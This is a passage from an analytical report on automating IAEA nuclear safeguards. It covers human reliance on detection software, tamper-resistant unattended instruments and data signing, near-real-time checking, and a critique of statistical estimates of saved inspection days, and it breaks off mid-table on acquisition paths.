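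In the first experiment, 37 people searched without help and found about 74 percent of the targets. In the other four experiments, blue boxes marked the supposed targets, and the researchers told participants that a machine-learning algorithm had drawn them. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often and in what way the boxes were wrong.

The boxes helped overall. In the second experiment, with 208 participants, people answered 87 percent of images correctly when the boxes were right half the time, and 97 percent when the boxes were right 95 percent of the time. Without boxes, people in the first experiment had answered 80 percent correctly. But participants were much better at rejecting false alarms than at finding targets the boxes had missed. When the boxes were right for 90 percent of images, participants rejected 89 percent of the false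 alarms but found only 52 percent of the missed targets. People without boxes had found 74 percent of targets. The comparison probably understates the harm, since only the second experiment was limited to workers with a record of high-quality work.

Missed targets are harder to correct than false alarms. To reject a false alarm, a person only has to look inside the box, but to find a missed target, they have to search the whole image, which is the work the software was meant to save. Response times suggest that many participants did search for unmarked targets and failed to find them. But the participants who accepted false alarms had answered faster, apparently without checking.

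In the last three experiments, which drew on a less selective pool of workers, participants found between 19 and 51 percent of the targets the algorithm had missed, depending on the condition. Warning them that the algorithm might miss targets, and that this was the most worrying error, did not help; they still found only about 30 percent. Participants who were told that correctly identifying the images *without* a target was the most important part of the task found 36 to 51 percent, compared with 20 to 30 percent for those told that all images mattered equally. They seem to have searched those images because they were responsible for declaring them empty.

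The 52 percent is a rough figure, because at 90 percent accuracy each person in the second experiment saw only four missed targets. The participants were also paid volunteers looking for letters, with little reason to try hard, and trained inspectors may do better. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues gave a more realistic task to online workers and a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts at Sandia. Participants looked for cooling towers in photographs, aided by boxes that were right 80 percent of the time. Wrong suggestions made the online workers less accurate than they were with no help, but did not make the experts less accurate. The researchers caution that experts may behave more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors would have reason to use such equipment.

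In other ways the letter task was easier than surveillance review. Most of its images contained a target, while most footage contains nothing of interest, and people are worse at finding rare things. Its participants also saw every image, whereas an inspector who skips unflagged footage cannot find the other half of the misses.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting software to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people can correct false alarms. The experiments offer some further support. With an aid that was 90 percent accurate, participants found 44 percent of the targets the aid missed when two thirds of its errors were false alarms, compared with 26 percent when one third were. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that an occasional visible mistake keeps reviewers alert.

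### How much people miss without software

To justify automation, software only has to do better than a tired person. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many events safeguards inspectors miss, but researchers have measured people doing similar work. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University that simulated surveillance with several cameras, participants missed about 45 percent of threats when two occurred in two hours. When 25 occurred in the same time, they missed 25 percent. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008), who studied people reviewing recorded footage, warn that wrong expectations about what to look for also make reviewers perform worse.

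By this standard, even the weak evidence from 11 events looks fairly good, because a miss rate of 24 percent would be no worse than the better of the two Carnegie Mellon results. Filtering could also make the inspector more reliable. If most of the events on a short list are real, the inspector doesn't have to stay alert for something that almost never happens.

The table combines the Sandia figures in a simplified example, which assumes that the software flags 90 percent of routine events and that people confirm 98 percent of what it flags. The last column covers an event that a state has designed so the software will not flag it.

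| Who looks at what | Chance of catching a routine event | Chance of catching an event designed to escape the software |
|---|---|---|
| Person searches everything without software | 74% | 74% |
| Person searches everything with software | 93% | 52% |
| Person looks only at flagged footage | 88% | 0% |

Software improves the review of routine events even if inspectors skip the footage it doesn't flag, unless the filter is very poor. For an event designed to fool the software, human review works better. The 74 percent figure for human reviewers is probably too high, since a state would try to fool them as well, but inspectors have some chance of catching the event only if they watch the footage.

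As a compromise, inspectors could review a random sample of the unflagged footage. If they reviewed a fifth of it and caught 74 percent of the events in that sample, an event designed to evade the software would have about a 15 percent chance of discovery. Over five separate movements, the chance of discovering at least one would be a little over half. The real figures would be lower, because events in unflagged footage are so rare that reviewers would struggle to stay alert. Still, the state could not know which footage inspectors would choose, and the checks would give the agency a continuing estimate of what its software misses. The Sandia result suggests that asking inspectors to certify that the sample is empty would work better than warning them that the software makes mistakes.

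### Does a person have to validate the output?

In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI with its staff. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), states that AI outputs "still need human validation" and that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A disclaimer leaves responsibility for these views with the participants, so they are not formal policy, but the Department of Safeguards edited the report and intended to use it in drafting its internal rules. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, also said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

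Some of the workshop's reasons were based on the technology of the time. The report describes AI as generating patterns from data rather than reasoning, which is no longer a fair description of the best models. It also calls hallucinations (plausible but false answers) "currently an inevitable feature" of generative AI. Hallucinations matter for a system that drafts text about a country, but a cask detector doesn't write text. Its errors are false alarms and misses, which a test can count. Scarce training data is also becoming less of a concern. The workshop suggested detecting unexpected movements with multimodal models, which need few labeled examples, and Puyleart and colleagues have since tried such models.

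Better models do not remove the shortage of *test* data. A future model might recognize a diversion without ever having seen an example, but the agency would still have no recordings of diversions to prove this to itself or its member states.

The objection that AI is a black box, whose decisions nobody can fully explain, has little force when the software flags an event. If it finds a picture of a cask that the operator never declared, the picture is the evidence, however the software found it. When the software flags nothing, the agency has no picture to show and must rely on the software's test record. A state that doubts its neighbor's clean result may then ask who built the filter and how they tested it. Some governments would certainly raise the fact that several of the tools come from American national laboratories.

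Other reasons in the report would apply to any model. The report calls for people to keep control of safeguards findings and conclusions, and for AI to fit the agency's legal mandate. Parada and colleagues add that the IAEA must be able to show that its methods are technically sound and unbiased. A safeguards conclusion can lead to a dispute between governments, and someone has to defend it and take the blame if it is wrong. The report's word "cannot" therefore covers two claims, that AI is not good enough to recommend conclusions and that states have given this job to an institution run by people. The first may stop being true as AI improves, but the second will remain true until states decide otherwise.

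But inspectors can be accountable for their reports without watching all the footage. They already sign reports that rely on laboratory results and seal examinations they did not carry out. They could rely on a filter in the same way if the agency had tested it, chosen an acceptable miss rate, and made someone responsible for the testing and the choice of rate.

Human validation, as the workshop's phrase suggests it, also doesn't address the most serious error, a missed event. Checking an output normally means opening the flagged events and deciding whether they are real. The Sandia participants were good at this, and it removes false alarms, but it can't catch events the software never flagged. To catch those, the agency needs people to review some of the footage the software didn't flag, or sensors that independently record the same movement.

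## What can cameras, sensors and seals do while no inspector is present?

A neutron detector responds to spent fuel whatever the shape or color of its container, so it can register a movement that image-recognition software misses. The IAEA reports that at the end of 2024 it had 180 unattended monitoring systems, mostly built around radiation detectors, at 64 sites in 26 states. It also had 1,359 cameras of its own and a smaller number of electronic seals. Each device records only one kind of fact, so the agency installs them in combinations whose records should agree.

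### One transfer, several records

At a CANDU plant, neutron and gamma detectors count the fuel bundles as they leave the core and go to the pond. A typical plant has around 20 sensors. When the fuel is later moved to dry storage, a detector on the cask measures neutrons and can run on batteries for up to eight weeks, and another at the silo measures gamma rays.

An electronic seal can then guard the loaded silo. The seal is a loop of optical fiber attached to a small electronic unit, which sends a pulse of light through the loop at short intervals. If someone opens the loop, the light stops arriving, and the unit records the date, time and duration of the opening. A metal seal shows only that someone has opened it since the last visit.

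Suppose the operator declares that one cask of fuel went from the pond to a silo on Monday. The table shows which questions each record would leave unanswered if the agency had no other records.

| Record | Possible explanation it leaves open | Record that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: a cask goes from the pond to the silo | The cask was empty | Neutron detector on the cask |
| Neutron detector: a steady reading on the road | The fuel went somewhere else | Cameras and gamma detector at the silo |
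| Gamma detector: fuel enters the silo | Someone took it out again a week later | Electronic seal on the silo |
| Seal: the silo was open for 40 minutes one night | Workers removed fuel, or only made a repair | Camera, which would show a crane and a cask if fuel came out |

To hide a removal, a state would have to falsify several records and make their times match. If it had an independent one-in-ten chance of defeating each of three instruments, its chance of defeating all three would be one in a thousand. In practice the chances may not be independent, because a state could arrange a power cut, which can disable all three instruments if they share a power supply. A clock that drifts by ten minutes can also make an honest transfer look suspicious.

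All four records could match the declaration even if the operator left a few bundles out when loading the cask, because the neutron detector shows only that the contents did not change on the way. The agency has to catch the omission by measuring or counting the fuel before it leaves the pond. Detecting that part of an item is missing is much harder than detecting that all of it is. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a better way to detect partial losses of spent fuel among its 17 top priorities for outside support.

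Some unattended instruments measure an industrial process instead of following an object. In a plant that enriches uranium, the agency wants to know the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in the gas flowing through the pipes. A gamma detector measures the uranium-235, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas. Dividing one by the other gives the enrichment:

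enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe / total uranium in the pipe

The agency first used this monitor at Natanz in Iran in January 2016. Because it measures continuously, inspectors need to take fewer samples. A similar device calculates a research reactor's power from the flow of its cooling water and the rise in the water's temperature. If the power is higher than declared, the operator may have been making plutonium. Both devices work because the agency can determine what it wants to know from a few physical quantities.

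### Trusting a device in someone else's building

The plant's staff are alone with the equipment for weeks or months at a time. They could open a device, swap it for another, feed it a false signal or alter its data in transit, so the agency needs a defense against each.

The first defense is the housing. The IAEA says its current cameras sit in containers that show signs of any attempt to open them. Inside, a protected core holds the image sensor, the main electronics and the camera's secret cryptographic keys. A core of this kind typically erases the keys if someone breaks into it, after which the camera can no longer produce acceptable pictures. Sealed boxes connected by special tubing enclose the enrichment monitor's parts, and a special paint reveals tampering.

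Digital signatures protect the data after it leaves the device. The camera reduces each picture to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. It then combines the hash with its secret key to produce a signature:

signature = sign(secret key, hash of the picture)

At headquarters, software computes the hash of the picture it received and uses a matching public key to check the signature. The public key can't create signatures, so nobody without the secret key can pass off an altered picture as genuine. If the signed data includes the time, nobody can present last week's picture as today's either.

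Encryption is meant to keep outsiders from reading the data. This matters to the host as much as to the agency, because pictures of a plant's interior could help a thief or a competitor.

A signature shows which device made a record, but not whether the device was recording the real scene. A photograph held in front of the lens would produce a correctly signed picture of the photograph, and a radioactive source placed beside a detector would produce correctly signed readings of that source. This is another reason to combine different kinds of instruments, since a photograph in front of a camera would not change a neutron detector's readings.

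The cable between a detector and the cabinet that holds its electronics is another weak point, because the raw signal may pass through it before any device has signed it. In the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which lists development work needing outside support, the agency called its method of detecting tampering with these cabinets obsolete and its replacement urgent. For the cables, it was developing a device that sends an electrical pulse down the wire and listens for echoes. A splice or a break reflects part of the pulse, and the delay shows where it is:

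distance to the splice = speed of the pulse × delay / 2

This device was still undergoing performance tests in mid-2025. The cryptography is probably the strongest part of the system, so a state that wanted to cheat would have more reason to target the cables, the cabinets or the scene in front of the lens.

Data also has to survive power cuts and broken connections. Draft standards from 2002 called for enough on-site storage for 100 days of data and batteries that could run the equipment at a reduced level for at least three hours. Current cameras can run on batteries for much longer. Because the data is stored locally, a broken link delays the record but doesn't destroy it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, technicians could still recover data from sites without a link once they could travel.

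Sharing equipment with the host saves money but makes it harder for the agency to trust the data. Besides its own cameras, the agency supports and uses 411 that belong to state or regional authorities. These authorities also supply mounting hardware and some of the review software. The agency has to reach its own conclusions, so it authorizes equipment for joint use and needs its own way to check that the data is genuine. An operator may also attach or detach an electronic seal without waiting for an inspector, because the seal logs each opening and the agency can compare the log with the operator's declaration. To open a container with an ordinary metal seal, the operator would have to wait for someone from the agency or break the seal.

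### Sending the data to headquarters

The agency began using remote data transmission in 1998. The data travels over the internet through a virtual private network, which encrypts it so outsiders can't read it. By 2022 the agency was receiving about 1,790 data streams from 32 states. At the end of 2024 it was receiving 1,927 from 167 facilities in 32 states.

The number of facilities with data links has grown slowly, from 137 in 2018 to 148 around the end of 2021 and 167 three years later. The number of states with them has hardly changed in recent years, so most of the growth has come from countries that had already accepted the technology. At the end of 2024 the agency had its own cameras at 231 facilities. At least 64 of these had no data link, so someone still had to collect the pictures there.

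The volume of data doubled in three years to about one terabyte a month in 2021. That is growth of roughly 26 percent a year, while the number of connected facilities was growing by about 5 percent a year. Newer cameras produce larger files. The IAEA wrote that producing software that could process so much data in so many formats was harder than running the network.

A data link also lets the agency check whether its equipment works. Without one, a camera that fails the day after an inspection may stay broken until the next visit, leaving a gap of months in the continuity of knowledge. Technicians who have a link can see the fault quickly and sometimes diagnose it remotely. They can also spot a deteriorating part and replace it before it fails. Preventing long gaps may matter as much as saving trips.

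### Software that compares the records

The Integrated Review and Analysis Package, a program the agency developed with the European Commission, shows inspectors the data from several instruments together, so an inspector who sees a peak in the gamma readings can check what the other instruments recorded at the same moment. It suits fairly simple installations.

Complex plants need more automation, especially when the operator is waiting for an answer. The Near Real Time System extends the package by automatically comparing the instrument data with the operator's declarations. It can then send the operator a "proceed" or "hold" message. The agency built the first such system in 2020 for a spent fuel facility at Chornobyl in Ukraine. The system is useful for steps such as welding a cask shut after loading, when keeping an inspector on site isn't practical. The operator can receive the inspectors'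 answer through the system within 2 to 48 hours.

For the fuel transfer described above, the rules might look like this:

- The neutron reading rises while the cask is in the pond hall and stays steady on the road.
- The gamma detector at the silo registers fuel within a set time after the cask arrives.
- The seal on the silo closes afterward and stays closed.
- The number of transfers matches the declaration.

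If every condition on the list holds, the operator can proceed. Unlike a neural network, the list needs no training pictures, and an inspector can tell a government exactly which condition failed. The list can be written because a legitimate transfer follows a known sequence, and any departure from it is suspicious, whatever the cause.

In surveillance review, an inspector can dismiss a false alarm in a minute. Here, a false "hold" may stop work at a plant for a day or more, so operators will press for fewer of them. A false "proceed" may let someone weld a cask shut before the agency notices that fuel is missing. Because flagging every doubtful case would stop work too often, the agency needs instruments accurate enough to keep both errors rare.

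This kind of checking is particularly important for the encapsulation plant Finland is building, which will seal spent fuel in canisters for burial deep in the bedrock at a repository called Onkalo. After burial, the IAEA will have no practical way to open a canister and measure the fuel again, so it has to verify the fuel beforehand. In August 2025, the agency expected the plant to start operating by early 2026.

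The software for Finland has taken longer than planned. In early 2022 the agency planned to have a system for Finland by mid-2023 and one for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan a few months earlier. By mid-2025 it had a first prototype for Finland, which it was still developing, and was working on a system for two facilities in Japan. Delays at the plants may explain part of this, but the software also takes staff several steps to prepare. They have to identify the points where instruments can measure the fuel, trace its route between them and compare this with what the operator will declare. They then work out who must respond to whom, and when, and write the rules. Most of this work starts again at each new facility, and so far this kind of automation has spread one plant at a time.

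### What 99.9 percent availability means

The agency says that its digital cameras, radiation measurement systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 percent of the time they were needed in the year to June 2025. More exactly, it defines availability as:

availability = 1 − (system failures / total number of system uses)

The agency's formula differs from the usual measure of availability, which is the share of time a system works. By the usual measure, 99.9 percent would allow less than nine hours of downtime a year. The agency's formula counts a failure once, whether it lasts an hour or three months, so one failure in 2,000 uses would give an availability of 99.95 percent. The figure also depends on what counts as one use, which the published definition does not specify.

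The agency attributes the result to backup components, modular designs and regular maintenance. If one of a site's two detectors breaks, the system may keep working. The figure is good evidence that the systems rarely fail, but it doesn't measure whether the records were useful, since scaffolding can block the view of a working camera.

### The people and money behind it

Technicians have to install the equipment, test it, service it and replace it when it wears out. The agency has nearly finished replacing an older generation of cameras. Specialists need to check the data network for security weaknesses every two years or so, at a cost of about 100,000 euros.

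Checking seals takes a lot of work. A laboratory tests each returned metal seal for radioactive contamination before anyone in Vienna examines it. The laboratory measures about 30,000 items a year, half of them seals. Seals that inspectors can check on the spot reduce the number sent to the laboratory. In some stores, the IAEA can use a laser curtain instead of individual seals to detect anyone or anything entering a defined area. It had installed laser curtains at five facilities by the end of 2024.

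The agency also needs the state's cooperation before it can send data out of a plant. They agree on practical arrangements in advance, including where the equipment goes and how the data leaves the building. Security authorities may have their own requirements. For example, Euratom approved a particular network product for sites in the European Union. The agency approved routine remote transmission from the reactors in the United Arab Emirates only in the year to June 2025, when the technology was already more than 25 years old.

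The 55,600 items in the department's asset register cost over 259 million euros, an average of about 4,700 euros each. They include computers and laboratory instruments as well as cameras and detectors, and the department uses them at headquarters and in 59 states. The standards discussed in 2002 called for tests equivalent to ten years of use, but some engineers objected that manufacturers often supported their products for only five to seven. Replacing everything at the original prices would cost about 26 million euros a year if it lasted ten years (16 percent of the 2023 safeguards budget), or 37 million if it lasted seven (23 percent). Neither figure includes the technicians' pay and travel.

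By 2022, information technology had overtaken equipment as the department's largest expense after staff. The regular budget pays for inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions from governments. The part of the safeguards program without regular funding grew from 45.7 million euros for 2018–2019 to 69.1 million for 2022–2023. A verifier that depends on donors for its tools may have trouble planning to replace those tools, and the IAEA is now looking for donors who will commit to sustained funding.

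### Designing the plant for monitoring

Much of the cost of an unattended system comes from fitting it into a building not designed for it. Workers may have to run cables through thick concrete walls, find power for the instruments and mount a camera where no crane will block its view. In an operating plant, they may have to do this in a radioactive area or wait for a shutdown. Most of these problems cost little to solve if designers plan for the equipment before construction. Designers can also reduce the number of instruments needed, for example by giving a fuel store one exit instead of three.

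This practice is called safeguards by design. It helps with software as well as hardware, because it settles early where the instruments will measure the material, and automatic comparison starts from those locations. The agency's draft plan for a plant in Japan that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium relies heavily on unattended instruments that transmit their data remotely. By mid-2025 the agency had built and tested four of the measurement systems, almost three years before the main building was due to be finished.

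A company that designs for safeguards has to devote money and attention to the verifier's needs while it is trying to get a new design licensed, and the savings go partly to the agency. The agency has been trying to persuade companies to do this. Madden writes that its 2026 symposium was to include a training day on safeguards for new reactor designs. According to Xinhua, Aparo listed closer work with industry and regulators among the advances since 2022 when the symposium opened.

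A reactor may run for 60 years, several times as long as the electronics that monitor it. Designers therefore need to leave space, power and access for instruments that do not exist yet. Early planning matters even more for reactors on ships or floating platforms, which inspectors cannot easily visit. For these, the IAEA wants equipment that reports the location and condition of the nuclear material in real time.

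## Has automation reduced the number of inspection days?

Inspectors' days in the field rose from 12,734 in 2014 to 14,302 in 2023, even though the number of facilities sending data to the IAEA remotely also rose, from 127 to 165. If the data links saved inspection days, the total does not show it. However, the amount of nuclear material grew by 22 percent, so field days per significant quantity fell by about 8 percent. Automation may explain some of that fall, but so may the spread of integrated safeguards.

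The 2014 figures come from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015), a restricted report to the agency's board that has since appeared online. It lists inspection effort by country, so it can be used to check several claims about savings.

Field days include travel and rest, so they can far exceed person-days of inspection. In 2014, inspectors spent 12 field days on Jamaica's one small reactor but only two person-days inspecting it. For all countries under integrated safeguards, the totals were 6,964 field days and 3,869 person-days. A data link that makes a journey unnecessary therefore saves more field days than person-days. Massimo Aparo was counting field days when he said, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, that inspectors had spent over 14,000 days "at nuclear facilities" and other locations in 2023. Person-days are a better measure of inspection work,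 partly because outside events can distort the field-day count. In 2021, Covid quarantine added 2,136 field days.

### A regression on four decades of data

Zoe Gastelum of Sandia National Laboratories, in *Quantifying Safeguards Innovations* (2024), carried out the first systematic statistical test of whether the agency's innovations had reduced person-days. She collected yearly figures for 1980 to 2022 from the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements and fitted a linear regression:

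person-days = *a* + *b*₁ × significant quantities + *b*₂ × facilities + *b*₃ × enrichment and reprocessing plants + *b*₄ × Additional Protocols + *b*₅ × remote data streams + *b*₆ × states under integrated safeguards + *b*₇ × voluntary contributions + *b*₈ × year

The method finds the values of *a* and the *b*s that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the actual person-days. Each *b*, called a coefficient, is the estimated change in person-days when its quantity rises by one and everything else stays the same. Gastelum expected the first four quantities, which represent the workload, to add inspection days, and the next three, which are the innovations, to reduce them. The year is included to account for any general upward trend.

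Only the result for integrated safeguards matched her prediction. Each additional state under them was associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year, and the result was highly statistically significant. But each additional remote data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days, which was also statistically significant. Voluntary contributions from governments made almost no difference. Among the workload factors, Additional Protocols were associated with more inspection, as were enrichment and reprocessing plants.

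The lack of an effect from voluntary contributions is less surprising given what they paid for. The agency spent 21.9 million euros of these contributions in 2014, including 7.6 million on a laboratory construction project and 6.4 million on monitoring in Iran, which added inspection days.

Gastelum then simplified the model. Removing the number of facilities from it changed little. She then kept removing the least significant quantity until only significant ones remained: Additional Protocols, integrated safeguards and the year. The puzzling result for remote data disappeared in this smaller model.

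As a further check, Gastelum replaced person-days with the number of inspections. In the full version of this model, none of the three innovations had a significant effect. She found a significant effect only after leaving out all the workload variables, and in that version each state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer inspections. That version explained little of the variation in the data, and she warns against using it for predictions.

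She found the result for remote data hard to explain, since transmission moves work directly from the plant to headquarters. She suggested that inspectors may have used the time they saved for other necessary work in the field.

### Why the coefficients cannot be right

The coefficients imply implausible totals. The agency received about 1,790 data streams in 2022, which at 2.5 person-days each would add roughly 4,500 person-days of inspection a year. The worldwide total in 2014 was probably only about 7,000, judging by the ratio of person-days to field days in countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Integrated safeguards would have saved about 12,000 person-days across the 69 states under them in 2022, far more than the agency seems to have spent on all inspections.

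The country figures make the second number, 176 days saved per state, look even less likely. In 2014, 21 of the 53 states under integrated safeguards had no person-days of inspection at all. Most of these have little or no nuclear material, so the agency can't have saved 176 days on each. Another 53 states had an Additional Protocol but had not yet received the broader conclusion, and the agency spent 136 person-days inspecting them in total. Ending all of those inspections would have saved less than the regression predicts for moving a single state to integrated safeguards.

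The coefficients are probably so large because the quantities in the model rose together. Additional Protocols spread from 1997 and integrated safeguards from 2001, mostly in the same countries. If both had grown by four states a year, a model in which each protocol adds 180 days and each move to integrated safeguards removes 170 would predict the same totals as a model in which they add 20 and remove 10. The data would show the difference between the two effects but not the size of either. In reality the two did not grow at exactly the same rate, so the regression can separate their effects to some extent, but not reliably.

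The two coefficients were of similar size with opposite signs. A state under integrated safeguards still has its Additional Protocol, so it counts toward both quantities. Taken literally, the model predicts that a state that signs the protocol and later moves to integrated safeguards ends up with about as much inspection as it started with. The formula has no term for a temporary effect, although Gastelum assumes that the extra work from the protocol is temporary. That assumption is reasonable because the agency examines a state closely for several years before drawing the broader conclusion.

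The study also covers only 43 years, and integrated safeguards existed in just 22 of them. The agency inspects mostly the same plants from one year to the next, so neighboring years resemble each other and provide less information than 43 independent cases would. When reporting remote data, the agency has sometimes counted facilities, sometimes states and sometimes individual systems. Gastelum left gaps of more than one year blank.

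Remote data could appear to increase inspection even if it doesn't. The agency may install the most equipment at the plants that need the most attention. Special assignments also coincided with the spread of data links. In 2014 the IAEA began monitoring an interim nuclear deal with Iran, which roughly doubled its verification work there. Field days in the group of states that includes Iran rose by more than 900 that year, almost as much as the worldwide increase. Gastelum left such assignments out of the model because they are rare, so the regression may attribute some of their effect to other variables that were rising at the time.

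The finding that remote data increases inspection should therefore carry little weight. Still, four decades of published data show no visible fall in field effort from remote transmission. That is evidence against a very large reduction, which would have been hard to miss, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What the agency and its former officials counted

In its annual report for 2010, the IAEA itself estimated that remote monitoring saved only about 277 person-days, or roughly 4 percent of the 2014 total estimated above. Spread over the 127 facilities connected in 2014, that would be about two person-days per facility per year. A saving of this size is plausible if inspectors no longer had to collect and review pictures on site but still had to visit for other reasons. It is also compatible with Gastelum's regression, because it would be too small to distinguish from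 ordinary year-to-year changes.

The IAEA estimated that integrated safeguards saved about 2,000 person-days in each of 2013 and 2014. It calculated this by subtracting each state's person-days in the current year from those in its last year before integrated safeguards. Inspectors spent 3,869 person-days in these states in 2014, so a saving of 2,000 means that inspection there had fallen by about a third.

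This method counts the effects of everything else that changed over the period as effects of integrated safeguards. Japan accounted for 38 percent of the group's remaining person-days, and its two reprocessing plants, at Rokkasho and Tokai, were shut down in 2014, which would have reduced the need for inspection under any rules. The starting year may also have been unusually busy, because it came at the end of the close examination that leads to the broader conclusion. On the other hand, the amount of material in these countries had grown, which would make the true saving larger than the estimate. The 2,000 days probably include some of the days saved by data links, so adding the 277 to them would count some days twice.

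*Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the saving to fewer visits to light water reactors, the most common type. The agency used to inspect these reactors every three months to meet its time limit for detecting a diversion of spent fuel. Under integrated safeguards it could extend the limit and drop the routine quarterly visits, which saved several hundred inspection days.

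In 2014, an average inspection at a power reactor under integrated safeguards took 2.2 person-days, so cutting three visits a year saves about 6.5 person-days per reactor, or 650 for a hundred reactors. Some of that time goes back into random inspections, which operators can't predict. The agency could cancel the visits without using machines to replace them because it had wider legal access and greater confidence in the country.

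An early estimate by Xerri and Nackaerts (2004), which Gastelum cites, was lower. They expected integrated safeguards to save about 5 percent of all person-days, and about 20 percent at reactors and plants making low-enriched fuel. The table compares the later estimates with what Gastelum's coefficient would imply for the same 53 states.

| Estimate | Change | Person-days saved per year |
|---|---|---|
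| IAEA, for 2010 | Remote monitoring | 277 |
| Cooley and colleagues | End of quarterly visits to light water reactors | Several hundred |
| IAEA, for 2014 | Integrated safeguards in 53 states | About 2,000 |
| Gastelum's coefficient × 53 | Integrated safeguards in 53 states | About 9,300 |

The first three estimates are all believable and suggest that the rule change saved several times as many inspection days as the data links did. Gastelum similarly argues that a temporary budget increase would pay for itself if it helped more states reach the broader conclusion. The remaining potential for savings is limited, though. In 2022, 37 states had both agreements but were not under integrated safeguards, and only 11 of them had significant nuclear activities.

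How inspections were organized also mattered. Cooley and colleagues write that basing inspectors in Toronto and Tokyo instead of Vienna doubled the number of inspection days they could do, because they spent less time traveling. One operator rearranged the work at three facilities so that a single team could inspect them all. Nobody seems to have recorded such savings systematically.

The same authors conclude that better equipment has had no significant effect on overall efficiency. They base this on the regular safeguards budget divided by the number of states, which rose from 0.63 million euros in 2010 to 0.78 million in 2019. But this ratio gives a state with one research reactor the same weight as Japan and doesn't adjust for the growing amount of nuclear material. The same budgets come to about 640 euros per significant quantity of material in 2010 and 660 in 2019, which is a fall after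 inflation. Neither ratio can isolate the effect of equipment, so the evidence for their conclusion is weak.

### Where the saved time went

Field days fell by 6 percent in the five years to 2014. The IAEA said that the verification and evaluation work at headquarters that made this possible had "comparably increased", and the number of regular staff hardly changed. Work had moved from the plants to the office, which still helps because an hour in Vienna involves no travel and doesn't disrupt the operator's work. But person-days exclude headquarters work, so the fall in field days doesn't reflect the increase there.

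The count also leaves out technicians' time. In 2014 they spent 361 days in the field installing and servicing cameras and another 473 on unattended monitoring systems. For comparison, a saving of 277 person-days corresponds to about 500 field days at the 2014 ratio. The technicians' work cannot all be attributed to the data links, because the agency would need most of the equipment anyway, but replacing inspectors with instruments still requires that work.

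The main problem with using inspection days to measure automation's effect is that the agency's budget largely determines them. If the agency has a fixed number of inspectors and more useful work than they can do, it will use each day that automation frees to inspect another plant or do a more thorough check. Coverage will improve, but the total number of days will stay the same however well the technology works. Gastelum's suggestion that inspectors filled the time with other tasks is consistent with this.

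The IAEA recently overhauled its state-by-state planning to concentrate its effort on the fastest and most sensitive routes to a weapon. By mid-2025 it had applied the new approach to 45 states with the broader conclusion, and it reported "a very limited impact" on the overall number of field activities. Inspectors shifted their attention within each country, but the agency had never planned for the total to grow.

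A better test would compare individual plants. The agency could take similar reactors that received data links in different years and record the hours that inspectors, reviewers and technicians spent on each before and after. If the hours fell at the connected plants but not at those still without links, and the checks remained equally thorough, the links would be the likely cause. The agency already has a method for estimating what safeguards cost in each state, so it should be able to collect most of this information.

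### How a large saving in one task shrinks

Even when automation works very well, it speeds up only part of the job. Suppose it makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

remaining work = (1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*

If surveillance review took up 30 percent of the work and software made it 50 times as fast, 71 percent of the work would remain. Infinitely fast software would still leave 70 percent. The inputs here and in the table are illustrative because the agency has not published how its staff divide their time among tasks.

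| Share of work automated | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% remains | 91% remains | 90% remains |
| 30% | 85% remains | 73% remains | 71% remains |
| 60% | 70% remains | 46% remains | 41% remains |

Once a task is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves little, and automating a second task saves much more. A fiftyfold speedup is also optimistic for surveillance review. In the earlier example based on the Joint Research Centre's tool, which used invented review times, the inspector's review work became only about 2.4 times as fast. If review were 30 percent of the total work, that speedup would leave 83 percent of the total.

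The agency could also save only a limited amount by cutting fieldwork. In 2014 the Department of Safeguards had 685 regular staff. If each worked 220 days a year, they worked about 151,000 days, and the 12,734 field days were only 8 percent of that. Travel made up 6 percent of safeguards spending, while staff costs made up 65 percent. Inspections are more important than their share of working days, but even if the agency replaced all of them with remote monitoring, it would still have most of its payroll.

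Automation also creates work, as the technicians' field days show. A fuller version of the formula is

remaining work = (1 − *f*) + *f* / *s* + new work

The new work includes servicing equipment, labeling pictures, testing models and investigating false alarms. If it took 5 percent of the original total, the 71 percent in the first example would become 76 percent. If the automated task had taken only 5 percent of the total, the same amount of new work would cancel the whole saving.

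## How much can data analysis contribute to a judgment about a whole country?

The Department of Safeguards spends most of its working time on headquarters work, which includes judging whole countries. An inspector can confirm that a pond holds the declared fuel, but the agency can draw the broader conclusion only if it also finds no sign of a secret plant anywhere in the state.

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for each state, made up of Department of Safeguards staff with the relevant expertise. The group can use the state's reports, the agency's own findings, open sources, and information from third parties such as other governments, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*.

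The group looks for facts that don't fit together. Suppose a state declares no enrichment work, but one of its universities publishes articles on fast-spinning rotors and a local company imports the strong steel used in centrifuges. Each fact could have an innocent explanation. If a dust sample from a nearby site then contains enriched uranium, those explanations become much harder to believe, and the group will want an answer from the state or a visit to the site.

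### Two routes to a bomb

The group also has to decide where the agency should look hardest. In acquisition path analysis, the group lists the routes the state could take to obtain enough material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA calls a route near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if two to five years, and long term if five years or more.

A hypothetical state has one power reactor, a pond of spent fuel, and no declared plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The times below are invented.

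| Route | Steps | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
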